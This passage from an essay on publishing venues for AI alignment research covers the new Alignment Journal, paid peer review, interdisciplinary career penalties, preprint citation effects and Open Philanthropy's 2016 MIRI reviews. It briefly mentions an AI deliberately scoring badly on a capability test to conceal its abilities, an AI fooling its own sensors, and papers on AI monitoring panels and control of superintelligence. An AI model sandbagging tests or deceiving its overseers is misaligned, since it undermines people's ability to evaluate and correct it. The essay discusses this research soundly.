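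Another commenter pointed to the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* as a discouraging precedent. It had published some safety research, such as Bill Hibbard's 2012 paper on how to design an AI so that it gains nothing by fooling its own sensors. But the commenter had heard safety researchers say that work published "at AGI" was probably not worth reading, and others recommend it for papers that could not get into "a real conference". This is hearsay, and the wording fits the annual AGI conference at least as well as the journal. Still, if authors send a journal only what others have rejected, readers will treat publication there as a bad sign, and authors with better papers will avoid it. Shimi had never heard of the journal, which gave the commenter's point some support.

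One commenter saw a paradox in the plan, since the journal was meant to win academic prestige for work that researchers had chosen partly because it had none. The commenter argued that people who worry about existential risk often choose a subject because it is important and academics neglect it, and that they and their funders tend to move on once academics value it.

This is too pessimistic. Alignment has become much more respectable since 2021, and many of its early researchers still work on it. But outsiders came to value the field mostly because AI advanced and alignment papers appeared at established conferences. A journal alone probably could not have persuaded them.

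### Carey's conditions for a journal

Carey expected the case for a journal to improve within one and a half to three years, and gave four conditions that should mostly be met before one is founded.

| Condition | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Three to ten times as many safety papers a year as causal inference had in 2021 | Probably met at AI conferences |
| About three strongly committed tenured professors at top-ten universities, and three sympathetic, highly cited ones, who want to be editors | Partly met |
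| More than 20 great papers a year that top AI journals will not take | Unknown |
| More than a 20% chance that another group starts a worse journal within three years | No longer applies |

Ten conferences had 1,282 safety papers in 2025. The field therefore meets the lower figure in the first condition if causal inference had fewer than about 430 papers in 2021. That is plausible counting only AI conferences, but not if one also counts statistics and epidemiology.

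The Alignment Journal's eight senior editors include Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford, Andrew Saxe of University College London and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, who helped develop the off-switch game. The board is close to what Carey wanted, but some of the other editors are not professors.

The number of great papers without a venue matters most, but nobody has counted them. Carey guessed that there were about two a year in 2021. The chairs of the NeurIPS position-paper track said they turned away some excellent papers in 2025, which suggests that such papers exist, although some of those may have found another venue.

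### Distill

*Distill*, a journal founded in 2017 by Chris Olah and other machine learning researchers, quickly earned respect but still closed. It published articles as web pages with interactive diagrams. One article, "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, is a good example of interdisciplinary AI risk research.

"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists", by Irving and Askell, discusses a safety method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which one is right. The method works only if honest arguments tend to persuade people, which a machine learning experiment alone cannot establish. The paper proposes replacing the AI systems with human debaters, so that social scientists could study the judges before machines can debate well. It reports no new machine learning results, so a conference reviewer might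 easily have rejected it.

Distill's volunteer editors stopped publishing in 2021. They were burnt out and had begun to doubt that authors needed a journal when they could publish similar web pages themselves. Even a respected journal can fail if its editors have too much work.

The founders of the Alignment Journal have tried to avoid burnout. They have a head of operations and a software lead, and they decided against interactive articles because these take too much effort. But under the plans on the journal's blog, they would pay reviewers and not editors, so editors could still burn out.

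*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) is a more encouraging precedent. It was founded in 2022, and by June 2026 its submissions were growing so fast that its editors limited how many papers each author could submit per year. But TMLR serves a much larger field, and some of its authors can present their papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, an arrangement the Alignment Journal doesn't have yet.

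### How the Alignment Journal works

The managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, started the journal because they thought no existing venue suited alignment research. In their view, traditional journals are slow and lack expertise in the subject. Machine learning conferences favour short-term gains in AI's abilities, and their reviewers are rushed. Workshops don't give authors a formal publication, and only the most popular work gets close scrutiny on online forums.

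This is a little harsh on the conferences, which now accept a lot of safety research. But Riedel and MacKinlay's first announcement addressed a narrower problem, the lack of a venue for theoretical and conceptual work that needs a stricter check than a blog post gets and does not improve a benchmark score.

The founders chose a journal over a conference so that papers could appear throughout the year and editors could recruit reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, not just among the authors. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), another specialist journal, made a change for similar reasons in October 2026. It used to review all its papers at once for an annual conference, and its editors found that this led them to choose reviewers for their availability, not necessarily their expertise. The journal now accepts papers all year and keeps the conference for presenting them.

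The eight senior editors decide what to publish. Besides the three professors already mentioned, they include the philosopher Seth Lazar and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents. Seven advisers, including Irving, Paul Christiano and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, do not normally handle papers. An adviser can act as an ombudsman and hear complaints against the editors.

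The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund paid for the Alignment Journal's first year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added some money, according to the organisers' post on the journal's staff and scope. NTT Research, where Riedel works as a physicist, provides in-kind support. The founders have promised to keep accepted papers online even if the project ends, but a publication in a defunct journal could be hard to explain to a hiring committee.

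### What reviewers earn

Reviewers at most journals work unpaid and often take months. Riedel and MacKinlay proposed paying them roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper, with more for speed and quality. Their example schedule has a base rate of $100 plus $20 per page, not counting appendices. An excellent review doubles the base rate. Reviewers also get $100 for each week they finish ahead of the four-week deadline, and $300 for writing a public summary of the paper.

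| | Standard review within three weeks | Excellent review within two weeks, with summary |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate for 20 pages | $500 | $500 |
| Bonus for quality | – | $500 |
| Bonus for speed | $100 | $200 |
| Public summary | – | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

Riedel and MacKinlay thought an average of about $3,000 per paper would be reasonable, since a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. Long papers would cost far more. At the base rate alone, three reviews of an 80-page law article would cost $5,100, or $1,700 each. They acknowledge that editors on a budget would favour short papers, and consider this appropriate because long papers take longer to review. But this preference would disadvantage papers that need space to introduce each discipline to readers from the others.

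They tested a simpler scheme on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference in a series on mathematical approaches to alignment. They offered reviewers $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for a public summary. Papers averaged 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, so with the summary each paper cost about $850.

Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to reply to authors after the conference. This might mean the journal should also pay for quick replies, but the conference deadline may have made the first reports prompt. When the organisers described the trial, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked for their views on the scheme, so it is weak evidence that payment improves reviews.

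Paying reviewers also creates problems. Some government researchers and foreign students cannot accept the money, though they can direct it to a charity. Reviewers may suspect that editors pay more for the verdict they want. Outsiders may see the payments as a way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money, which would hurt a journal that needs respect from outside the field.

### Public summaries and named reviewers

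Reviewers are anonymous while they assess a paper. If the editors accept it, the plan is to publish the reviewers' names by default, along with a "reviewer abstract" in which one of them describes what the paper contributes, where it is weak and who should read it. If the authors object and cannot agree on a change with the editors and reviewers, they can withdraw the paper.

An ODYSSEY paper by Abram Demski shows how useful this can be. Demski studied updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before making its observations, and asked when such an agent would have no reason to rewrite itself. The reviewer abstract was written by Daniel Herrmann, one of the philosophers who tested lie detectors for language models. Herrmann explained that, by Demski's first theorem, an agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice won't prefer to rewrite itself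 in certain fair problems. He also warned that the theorems depend on strong assumptions, that mathematicians might find the proofs "anticlimactic", and that the framework is less suited to comparing rival decision theories.

Reviewer abstracts are more useful for interdisciplinary papers than for most others. Readers could not tell from an ordinary acceptance whether anyone had checked the legal argument in the liability paper. One reviewer writes the abstract but can use the other reviewers' comments. For the liability paper, that reviewer could report that the capability test is sound but the treatment of causation is thin.

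Authors, by contrast, are not anonymous, because they must post a preprint under their own names on arXiv, SSRN, PhilPapers or one of two other servers before submitting. This makes ideas public quickly, but little-known authors lose the protection from bias that they would have at *Ergo*. The editors make exceptions for papers that the appropriate server does not accept, which should help people with position papers that arXiv now refuses until they have been peer reviewed.

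The journal is archival, but it will consider a substantially extended version of a workshop or conference paper. A paper like "Corrigibility" could therefore present its problem at a workshop and be submitted to the journal once it included a new result. Adding proofs omitted from the first version would not be enough.

### The first submissions

The editors opened submissions to everyone in October 2026, as planned. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced the opening in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October. That day the journal's home page listed four papers under review and none published.

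Anyone can volunteer to review a listed paper, and the editors decide whether they are qualified. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three. Since the editors list papers only after the desk-rejection stage, readers will be able to work out which ones were later rejected or withdrawn. Some authors may not want to take that risk with a journal that can't yet offer much prestige.

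Three of the four papers are theoretical. One is about whether a group of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions when none of the reviewers is fully aligned. Suppose reviewer A values an action at *h* + *x* and reviewer B at *h* − *x*, where *h* is its value to humans and *x* is something humans don't care about. If each reviewer approves only actions it values above zero, then any action both approve has a combined value, 2*h*, above zero, so it benefits humans. An action with *h* = −1 and *x* = 5 is worth 4 to A but −6 to B, so B blocks it. The paper proves exactly when a panel's approval guarantees that an action benefits humans, including when an action can pass despite some disapprovals.

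Another of the theoretical papers is about when an AI that pursues a slightly wrong version of human values would cause a catastrophe. The third proves that a sufficiently general agent must contain a model of its environment. The remaining paper surveys methods of controlling superintelligent AI, focusing on their limitations. The editors normally desk-reject surveys "without deep synthesis", so their decision to send this one to review suggests that they will at least consider a critical survey.

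### Which papers gain a home

The editors' main criteria are that a paper is correct, improves our understanding of intelligent systems, and is the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. They also want its main claim to remain significant without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. This is almost the opposite of what many conference reviewers look for, and it keeps a paper from becoming obsolete when a new model comes out.

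The formal theory of agents benefits most from the journal. The editors welcome work on decision theory, game theory and agent foundations, and they also want impossibility theorems and failed attempts at formalisation, which are hard to publish elsewhere.

Conceptual arguments also have a good chance if they are "precise enough to be wrong". "Risks from Learned Optimization" would probably have qualified, since it describes a way that training could fail in many kinds of system. The editors welcome moral philosophy, including metaethics, and Lazar can recognise good work in it. But a philosopher with a paper that *Philosophical Studies* might accept is still better off trying there first, because a philosophy department will know that journal.

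The journal does not provide a venue for governance proposals. The editors call alignment "inherently interdisciplinary", but list "societal impacts, ethics, and governance of AI" among the topics they are currently unlikely to review. They also desk-reject position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. They may therefore welcome a paper on what an AI should value, but probably not one on what a government should require of its developer.

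This restriction is reasonable for a new journal. None of the eight senior editors is a law professor, and they would struggle to judge a paper on tort law or find people who could. Riedel and MacKinlay asked for reviewers with governance expertise in their first announcement, and the editors say they may consider the subject later. But for now the journal is interdisciplinary mainly across mathematics, computer science and philosophy.

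Strategic forecasts face similar difficulties. A forecast fitted to recent AI models loses its evidence without them, and most forecasts are about society as much as AI. A general model like the one in "Racing to the Precipice" has a better chance because it uses game theory and does not depend on any dataset.

The journal would almost certainly decline the liability paper. One problem in that paper, the incentive to score badly on a test that triggers a heavier rule, could also lead an AI to conceal its abilities. The journal might well be interested in a paper that proved when a tester could detect this, but the proposal to change the law would have to be published elsewhere.

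### Other options for governance papers

*Risk Analysis* and several law reviews already take work on governing catastrophic AI risk, though it is a small part of what they publish. *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance*, a recent journal from Cambridge University Press, covers AI regulation more generally.

The Unjournal, which the economist David Reinstein started in 2022, offers something closer to the Alignment Journal's paid reviews. According to the EA Forum, it organises and funds public evaluations and ratings of research hosted elsewhere, with an initial focus on quantitative work in economics, policy and social science. Reinstein also co-wrote the Alignment Journal's October announcement. The Unjournal is not a journal, so authors can still publish a paper it has evaluated in one. Its evaluations would suit an estimate of how much insurance AI developers should buy better than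 a long argument about negligence, and a law school would be unlikely to count an evaluation as a publication.

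## What publishing outside recognised venues did to credit and citation

Authors who leave a paper on arXiv or a forum can lose credit, meaning jobs, tenure, grants and recognition for having had an idea first. They can also lose citations if other researchers never find the paper or prefer not to cite it. The two losses don't always go together. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has thousands of citations but still appears on its authors' CVs as a preprint, while many papers in respectable journals are rarely cited.

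### How a hiring committee reads a list of preprints

Suppose an applicant for a computer science post lists two arXiv preprints, a non-archival workshop paper and five forum posts. A committee with 300 applications can't read everyone's work, so its members will probably look first for conferences they know. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, note that people who hire, promote or fund researchers treat ICLR acceptance as a sign of quality. This applicant has no such acceptance, so somebody has to read the preprints or trust a letter of recommendation. The workshop paper shows that a few specialists found the idea worth discussing. The committee may ignore the forum posts because it can't tell whether anyone competent checked them.

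The committee may be giving ICLR too much weight. Arbuzov and colleagues found that the number of reviewed papers grew eightfold between the 2023 and 2027 conferences, and that more of them now have scores near the cutoff, where an ordinary difference of opinion decides which get in. But a committee short of time may still prefer a weak signal to none.

Staff at an AI safety institute would read the same list differently, because they may already know the posts and have argued with the author about them.

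AI risk researchers have said that publishing outside recognised venues harms them, but documented cases are hard to find. One academic wrote in a 2023 online discussion that people who do not publish cannot get jobs or funding. Another participant warned that someone could take an idea from a forum post, publish it and get the credit. Neither named anyone this had happened to. The clearest example is Peter Salib, who mostly finished his tenure case before turning to AI risk. Rejected applicants seldom learn the reason, so the lack of documented cases does not show that the problem is rare.

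### Grants and jobs for interdisciplinary researchers

Studies of other fields give better evidence. The Australian Research Council funds basic research in every discipline through one annual competition. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed all 18,476 proposals from five years, including the unsuccessful ones. Applicants choose from 1,238 research fields and say what percentage of the project belongs to each. Bromham and colleagues used this to give every proposal a score *d*, from 0 for a single field to 1 for an even split between very different fields. The probability of funding that best fits their data is

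1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403*d*))

Bromham and colleagues put the funding success rate at 20.5% for proposals in one field and 14.7% for the most interdisciplinary ones. The gap remained when they accounted for the main field, the number of investigators and the university. They could not tell whether assessors were unable to judge every part of a mixed proposal or the mixed proposals were worse on average.

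Interdisciplinary researchers also do worse when competing for the best academic jobs. *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines* (Zheng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) covers 32,977 people who earned doctorates between 2005 and 2018 and then got tenure-track posts at American universities. It measures interdisciplinarity with the Rao-Stirling index, which multiplies the shares of a researcher's work in each pair of fields by the distance between those fields and adds up the results, counting each pair twice. If half of someone's work is in computing and half in law, and the distance between them is 0.9, the index is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

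In four of the five broad fields they studied, an increase of 0.1 in this index was associated with 10.5% to 13.1% lower odds of a post at a university in the top 5%. If the odds were 12% lower, a candidate's chance would fall from 5% to about 4.4%. The exception was mathematics and computing, where many AI researchers work. The penalty fell mainly on people who stayed in the field of their doctorate. Being interdisciplinary made little difference for those whom a top university hired into another field.

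Everyone in that sample had found a tenure-track post, so the study cannot show how many interdisciplinary researchers failed to find one. Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024), in *Slow convergence*, followed 154,021 people with biomedical doctorates, whatever they did next. Half of the most interdisciplinary 1% had stopped publishing within about eight years, while it took more than 20 years for half of the moderately interdisciplinary researchers to stop. Some of those who stopped may have left for good jobs in industry. But Kniffin, Hanks and colleagues (2020), in *Dissertators with Distantly Related Foci Face Divergent Near-Term Outcomes*, found that people with interdisciplinary dissertations earned less in their first year after the doctorate, which suggests that employers were not competing for them. AI safety graduates may do better, since AI companies also want to hire them.

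### How much of this is due to missing venues?

All these researchers had journals to publish in, so their difficulties don't by themselves show the effects of lacking a venue. *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026) lists "scarce publication venues" as one barrier to interdisciplinary work, along with poor incentives, limited funding and pressure for quick results.

The closest parallel to an AI risk researcher's position comes from British business schools. *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research* (Rafols, Leydesdorff and colleagues, 2011) compares three leading schools with three centres for innovation studies, a field that draws on economics, sociology and the natural sciences. It scores each institution's papers using a list of ranked journals, where the top rank counts as 5.

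| | Innovation studies centres | Business schools |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in ranked journals | 43–74% | 69–93% |
| Average rank of those journals | 2.5–2.8 | 3.0–3.9 |
| Citations per paper | 2.7–5.1 | 2.9–5.3 |

The centres' papers attracted about as many citations as the schools' papers, but appeared in journals that the list ranked lower or left out. The top-ranked journals were almost all in management, business and finance. Rafols and colleagues point out that a researcher who must submit four papers for assessment needs to write eight if half of them appear in unlisted journals. Funding widened the gap between schools and centres, because papers in the lowest rank earned nothing and those in the next three earned money in the ratio 1 : 3 : 9. By their calculation, a school whose average rank was 50% higher than a centre's would get 120% more money. Six institutions are a small sample,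 and the citation averages are imprecise. But an AI safety paper in IASEAI's new proceedings could likewise receive less credit if a department's list of good venues leaves the proceedings out.

*Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) examined 128,950 submissions to 62 science and technology journals, including rejected papers. Papers whose titles and abstracts mixed disciplines were less likely to be accepted, but papers whose references did so were more likely. According to *Study* (Hindi, 2025), the university's account of the work, an increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between papers, was associated with a 1.2-percentage-point lower chance of acceptance for a mixed topic and a 0.9-point higher chance for mixed references. The penalty for a mixed topic was smaller at journals that call themselves interdisciplinary, so a suitable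 venue does seem to help. However, a difference of about one percentage point would not explain why a whole literature ended up on websites.

Other evidence suggests that most of the difficulty comes before a paper reaches a reviewer. For *Prominent but Less Productive*, Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015) collected about 32,000 articles by almost 900 scientists at American research centres. In their comparison, a scientist more interdisciplinary than 80% of the others published 24 articles and had 297 citations, while one more interdisciplinary than only 20% published 26 and had 253. After accounting for the citations lost by publishing fewer articles, Leahey and colleagues put the overall effect on citations slightly below zero. Interdisciplinary scientists also had more papers that did very well and more that nobody noticed.

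In 711 articles from two journals, Leahey and colleagues found no sign that interdisciplinary papers spent longer in review, which suggests that reviewers were not the obstacle. Among the scientists' working papers on arXiv, those that journals later published were, if anything, more interdisciplinary than those that remained unpublished. Leahey (2017), in *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity*, attributes the lower productivity to the time it takes to learn another field's ideas and the trouble team members have understanding one another. Teams that had worked together before lost less productivity, and scientists who wrote separate papers in different disciplines published more than their colleagues.

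On that evidence, splitting the liability paper into three would be better for its writers' careers, although it would lose the idea that connects the parts. Even with a perfect venue, the computer scientist would still have to learn some tort law. But Leahey and colleagues mostly studied scientists and engineers who already had venues for their papers. Their sample did not include arguments without experiments, the kind that machine learning reviewers find hardest to accept, so reviewers may matter more for AI risk than they did in this study.

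### How a preprint or a forum post gets cited

Forum posts are harder to find, and therefore to cite, than arXiv papers because they seldom appear in Google Scholar, which covers arXiv. Google Scholar also shows how many citations each paper has, which attracts readers, some of whom then cite the paper. In 2022 this visibility was one of the main arguments for turning the best forum posts into arXiv papers.

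Authors who find relevant work outside recognised venues must then decide whether they can respectably cite it. The survey article *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026) describes it as commonly accepted that surveys should focus on peer-reviewed work. It made an exception for arXiv because important AI papers may never go through review, found 78 candidates there and included three. Some of the other 75 may have been off topic, but the survey also required preprints to meet the standard of a good journal in its field.

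Journals increasingly cite preprints that no editor has selected, but this will last only if researchers continue to trust them, according to *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026). In machine learning, citing arXiv is normal, but citing a forum post still looks odd. An author who expects a reviewer to object can instead cite a later paper that repeats the post's idea, and the person who had the idea first loses the citation and the recognition.

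Posting on arXiv may also help papers that do get into a venue. Feldman, Lo and Ammar (2018), in *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints*, looked only at papers from leading computer science conferences. Papers that authors posted on arXiv before acceptance had 65% more citations in the following year than those posted afterwards, controlling for the conference, the authors' earlier influence and the time online. Feldman and colleagues warn that early posting may not have caused the difference, since authors might, for example, be quicker to post their best work.

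### Goodhart's law and other anecdotes

The few citation figures that AI risk researchers have offered for forum posts turned into papers come from David Manheim. Scott Garrabrant had written a forum post describing several ways Goodhart's law can operate. The law says that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it, as when a school judged on test scores teaches only the test. Manheim thought the post should be a paper, and he, Garrabrant and others spent about another hundred hours extending and formatting it for arXiv. The paper had seven citations in its first year and about 50 more over the next few years.

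Manheim's two later examples had no citations in Google's index when he reported these figures, the year after he posted them. One was his paper with Issa Rice on why people work on agent foundations. The other was a report on modelling the risks of advanced AI, from a project that took at least a thousand hours. So work posted on arXiv can still go uncited, even when it took a lot of effort.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has thousands of citations and "Risks from Learned Optimization" has hundreds, but these counts don't show that a preprint loses nothing. "Concrete Problems" came from famous laboratories and would have found readers anywhere. The Goodhart paper had a larger potential audience than Rice and Manheim's, because it was about a problem that anyone who trains AI systems can run into, while theirs was for people already interested in a small field. We don't know whether any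 of these papers would have had twice as many citations in a journal or about the same number.

Differences in quality also make comparisons between venues misleading. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) used authors' own rankings of the papers they had submitted to ICML in 2023. Among both accepted and rejected papers, those that authors ranked highly had more citations over the next 16 months than those they ranked low. Authors evidently knew something about their papers that the decision did not reveal. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* found that many papers ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2019 also later received many citations, some of them perhaps after acceptance elsewhere.

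*Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (2024) found that a paper's early citations predict its later ones well, while the effect of the venue is small and unreliable. That may understate the venue's effect, because some of the early citations could result from publishing at a famous conference.

### Comparisons that could settle it

A better method is to follow one paper before and after a journal publishes it. Traag (2019), in *Inferring the causal effect of journals on citations*, did this with arXiv preprints, mostly in physics and mathematics, and matched 727,186 of them to a published version. In Traag's model, a preprint attracts citations at a rate *φ*, which depends on the paper and its authors. Once it appears in a journal, the rate becomes *φθ*, where *θ* is the journal's effect. The expected total in the long run is about

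*m*(e^(*φθ*) − 1)

where *m* controls how quickly a new paper starts to collect citations. Suppose *m* is 30 and *φ* is 0.25. If the paper stays on arXiv, *θ* is 1 and the total is about 9. If a journal makes *θ* equal to 4, the total is about 52. The rate is four times as high but the total is six times as high, because citations lead to more citations.

Traag found that high-impact journals chose papers that would have been cited more anyway, and that publication there increased their citations further. By these estimates, an article on condensed matter physics that got about 200 citations after appearing in *Nature* would have got fewer than 10 on arXiv alone. The effect is probably much smaller in machine learning, where researchers routinely read and cite preprints. Traag counted only citations from published articles, which may understate how often preprints were cited. Traag also suggested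 that well-known authors might gain less from a journal than junior ones.

Something similar would be possible for AI safety. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) identifies 10,416 ICLR submissions from 2019 to 2025 with scores close to the cutoff, 4,922 accepted and 5,494 rejected. A researcher could pair accepted and rejected safety papers on the same topic, from the same year and by authors of similar reputation. Since acceptance near the cutoff is partly luck, a later difference in citations would mostly reflect the venue. The researcher would need to treat rejected papers that later got into another conference separately, and would have few governance proposals to compare.

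The Alignment Journal may eventually provide data on how publication affects citations of conceptual and theoretical work, because it requires authors to post a preprint before they submit. Suppose its papers average four citations a year before acceptance and ten afterwards, while similar preprints that no venue publishes go from four to seven over the same period. Publication in the journal would then account for about three of the six extra citations a year. This comparison will need several years of papers.

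### The "Publish or Perish" dispute

In March 2023 the machine learning researcher David Krueger published a short post, "Publish or Perish", about conversations with AI safety researchers outside universities. Krueger had urged them to write up their work for machine learning venues. They answered that they could simply talk to each other, did not know how to write such papers and had no time to learn. Krueger replied that this left out people they didn't know, some of whom might have useful expertise, and concluded that funders should perhaps pay only for work that outsiders could read and judge. Krueger added, admittedly cynically, that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because anyone who wants to work on the subject has to talk to them.

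Steven Byrnes, whose series on brain-like AI was later refused by arXiv, disagreed. Byrnes had worked on alignment full-time for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper about it, and said the decision was not close. Byrnes argued that preparing results for a machine learning conference could halve the time some people had for solving problems and explaining the answers to colleagues, or tempt them to choose different problems. A blog post without the field's jargon might reach machine learning researchers just as well, in far less time. Byrnes, whose own work was closer to neuroscience, wrote posts for neuroscientists and emailed them for comments, and believed that more of them knew the ideas than if the same effort had gone into journal articles.

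Manheim thought Byrnes was weighing the wrong costs and benefits, because most of the benefit of publication goes to other people, and authors who consider only their own benefit will publish too little. Byrnes answered that authors are instead pushed towards publishing, because grants, jobs and status come from visible signs of progress rather than progress itself. Manheim agreed that people often chase such signs, but said researchers can also easily mistake their work for progress when somebody else has already done it, which a reviewer would quickly have pointed out.

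Byrnes has the better argument about Byrnes's own work, since a machine learning conference would have been a poor place for it, but the argument is much less convincing as general advice. As Manheim pointed out, few people contact strangers in another field so energetically, and Byrnes already had a doctorate. The weakness of Krueger's proposal is that if funders paid only for publications, researchers would have another reason to avoid subjects that conferences rarely accept, and they would write even fewer forecasts and papers on agent theory. Asking grant holders to post a readable preprint would achieve much of what Krueger wanted with fewer drawbacks, and Manheim also recommended starting with that.

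### Who loses most

Junior academics have the most to lose. A doctoral student has perhaps five years to produce a few papers, and the next employer may know the student only by those papers. If two of them are governance proposals that each spend a year moving between venues, the student may apply for jobs with nothing but preprints. A tenured professor can wait, and a famous one can get a citation for a blog post. Junior philosophers and lawyers are probably worse off than junior computer scientists, because their departments care more about journals and because Zheng and colleagues found no general penalty in computing.

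Staff at AI companies and independent institutes lose much less by publishing outside recognised venues. Their managers can judge the work directly, and when Adam Shimi proposed an alignment journal in 2021, none of the big alignment institutions was pushing its researchers to publish. The lack of recognised publications hurts them mainly if they later want a university job, since a hiring committee may treat several years of excellent internal reports as a gap. Independent researchers who live on grants are somewhere in between, because a funder who knows the field may accept forum posts but a government research council probably will not.

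The loss can also change what people work on. Berkes and colleagues found that researchers who started out interdisciplinary became less so, on average, over their careers, possibly because of the difficulties they had met. A student who expects these difficulties may choose to work on interpretability rather than liability from the start, and can still build a good CV.

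## How the lack of peer-reviewed venues affected the field's academic standing

The lack of recognised venues may also have damaged the reputation of AI risk research as a whole. The argument is that researchers released interdisciplinary papers without peer review because they had no suitable venue for them, so academics discounted the work and fewer of them joined the field.

A competing explanation is that academics' doubts came before the lack of venues. Academics thought AI risk was science fiction, or saw too little evidence for it, so reviewers rejected the papers and few people wanted to found a journal for them.

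The lack of venues and academics' doubts about the subject may each partly explain the field's low standing, because doubts keep papers out of venues and the shortage of reviewed papers then deepens the doubts. If the lack of venues was the main problem, a good journal could have raised the field's standing years ago. Overcoming doubts about the subject itself would have required better evidence or more persuasive advocates.

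### Did reviewed papers change minds?

Much of the best-known work appeared only online, but some early papers passed peer review, including Chalmers's paper on the singularity (2010), Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) and "The Off-Switch Game" (2017). If academics objected mainly to the lack of review, these papers should have earned the subject some respect.

The field's few peer-reviewed papers do not seem to have earned it much academic standing. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment research as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compares their attitude to suspicion of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Neither mentions peer review in the article, which favours the view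 that the field's low standing had other causes. But a handful of papers over seven years may have been too few to change many minds.

### The 2016 reviews of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The best evidence of what academics thought of the work after reading it comes from reviews that Open Philanthropy organised in 2016, when it was considering a large grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Open Philanthropy organised its own reviews because MIRI's research did not always belong to an academic subfield and few people were clearly qualified to judge it.

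The institute chose five recent results, favouring work by newer staff at the funder's request. Four were about logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. The fifth was about how a computer system could reason reliably about systems like itself. Only the fifth had appeared in the proceedings of an established theorem-proving conference. Two of the others were preprints, one was an unfinished draft, and one was the still unpublished result that became "Logical Induction".

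Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. It also consulted four technical advisers who knew the debate about AI risk: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the institute's research agenda. No outside reviewer assessed the unpublished result, because the institute had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential.

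The outside reviewers assessed whether the reasoning was sound, whether the results were new, how hard they were to get, and what they added to the theory of reasoning. The review form, reproduced in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), suggested measuring difficulty by how many months a graduate student would need to make similar progress. The advisers instead assessed whether the work advanced the institute's agenda and whether more of it would make AI safer. This division was sensible for interdisciplinary work because logicians did not have to forecast the future of AI.

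Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". After talking to its advisers, the funder likened the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally doubted that solving these problems was crucial to safety. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. AI's progress since then has come from deep learning.

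The theorem-proving paper was the exception. Its outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and called the paper exceptionally well written. It was also the only one a recognised venue had already accepted. One review of one paper cannot show that the venue was the reason for the favourable response, but writing for theorem-proving specialists may have helped its authors explain their work to another specialist.

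The reviews also found mistakes. One outside reviewer reported gaps in the main proof of a preprint on learning from delayed feedback, and pointed out that the preprint reinvented an existing framework. The institute then added clarifications to the preprint. A conference reviewer might have found the same problems earlier.

### How the institute replied

Nate Soares, the institute's executive director, predicted lukewarm reviews before the reviewers started. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) gives the probabilities.

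| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Asymptotic Convergence (delayed feedback) | 8% | 57% | 35% |
| Optimal Predictors (unfinished draft) | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| Proof-Producing Reflection (theorem proving) | 10% | 65% | 25% |

Soares's predictions were broadly right, but they gave the paper that most impressed its reviewer only a 10% chance of a good outside review. Soares also expected no serious technical flaws, and later conceded that the proof in the delayed-feedback paper was "a bit lax".

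The main defence was that two of the papers were interesting only together, so a reviewer who read just one had little reason to be excited. "Inductive Coherence" describes probabilities that respect logic, so the probabilities of two claims that cannot both be true never add up to more than 1. "Asymptotic Convergence" describes probabilities that follow patterns, such as the frequencies of pi's digits. The simple ways of achieving these aims were incompatible, and the attempt to combine them led to "Logical Induction".

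Soares also explained that the institute chose questions that didn't suit established methods, because academics were already working on the others. The results were "often an awkward fit for academia". So the institute's strategy partly caused the lack of a venue. Neither the causal chain nor the competing explanation accounts for this.

His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the ideas most useful for safety would have very simple cores, and that reviewers who had not struggled with the problem for years would think they could have come up with those ideas themselves. That may be true, but it gives outsiders no way to tell a deep simple idea from a shallow one.

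Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000 for one year. This was still the largest grant MIRI had received, according to its announcement (MIRI, 2016). In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years, and recalled how hard it had been to evaluate the research. By then an outside machine learning researcher had reviewed "Logical Induction" very favourably. Expert review outside a peer-reviewed venue could evidently improve MIRI's standing with a funder.

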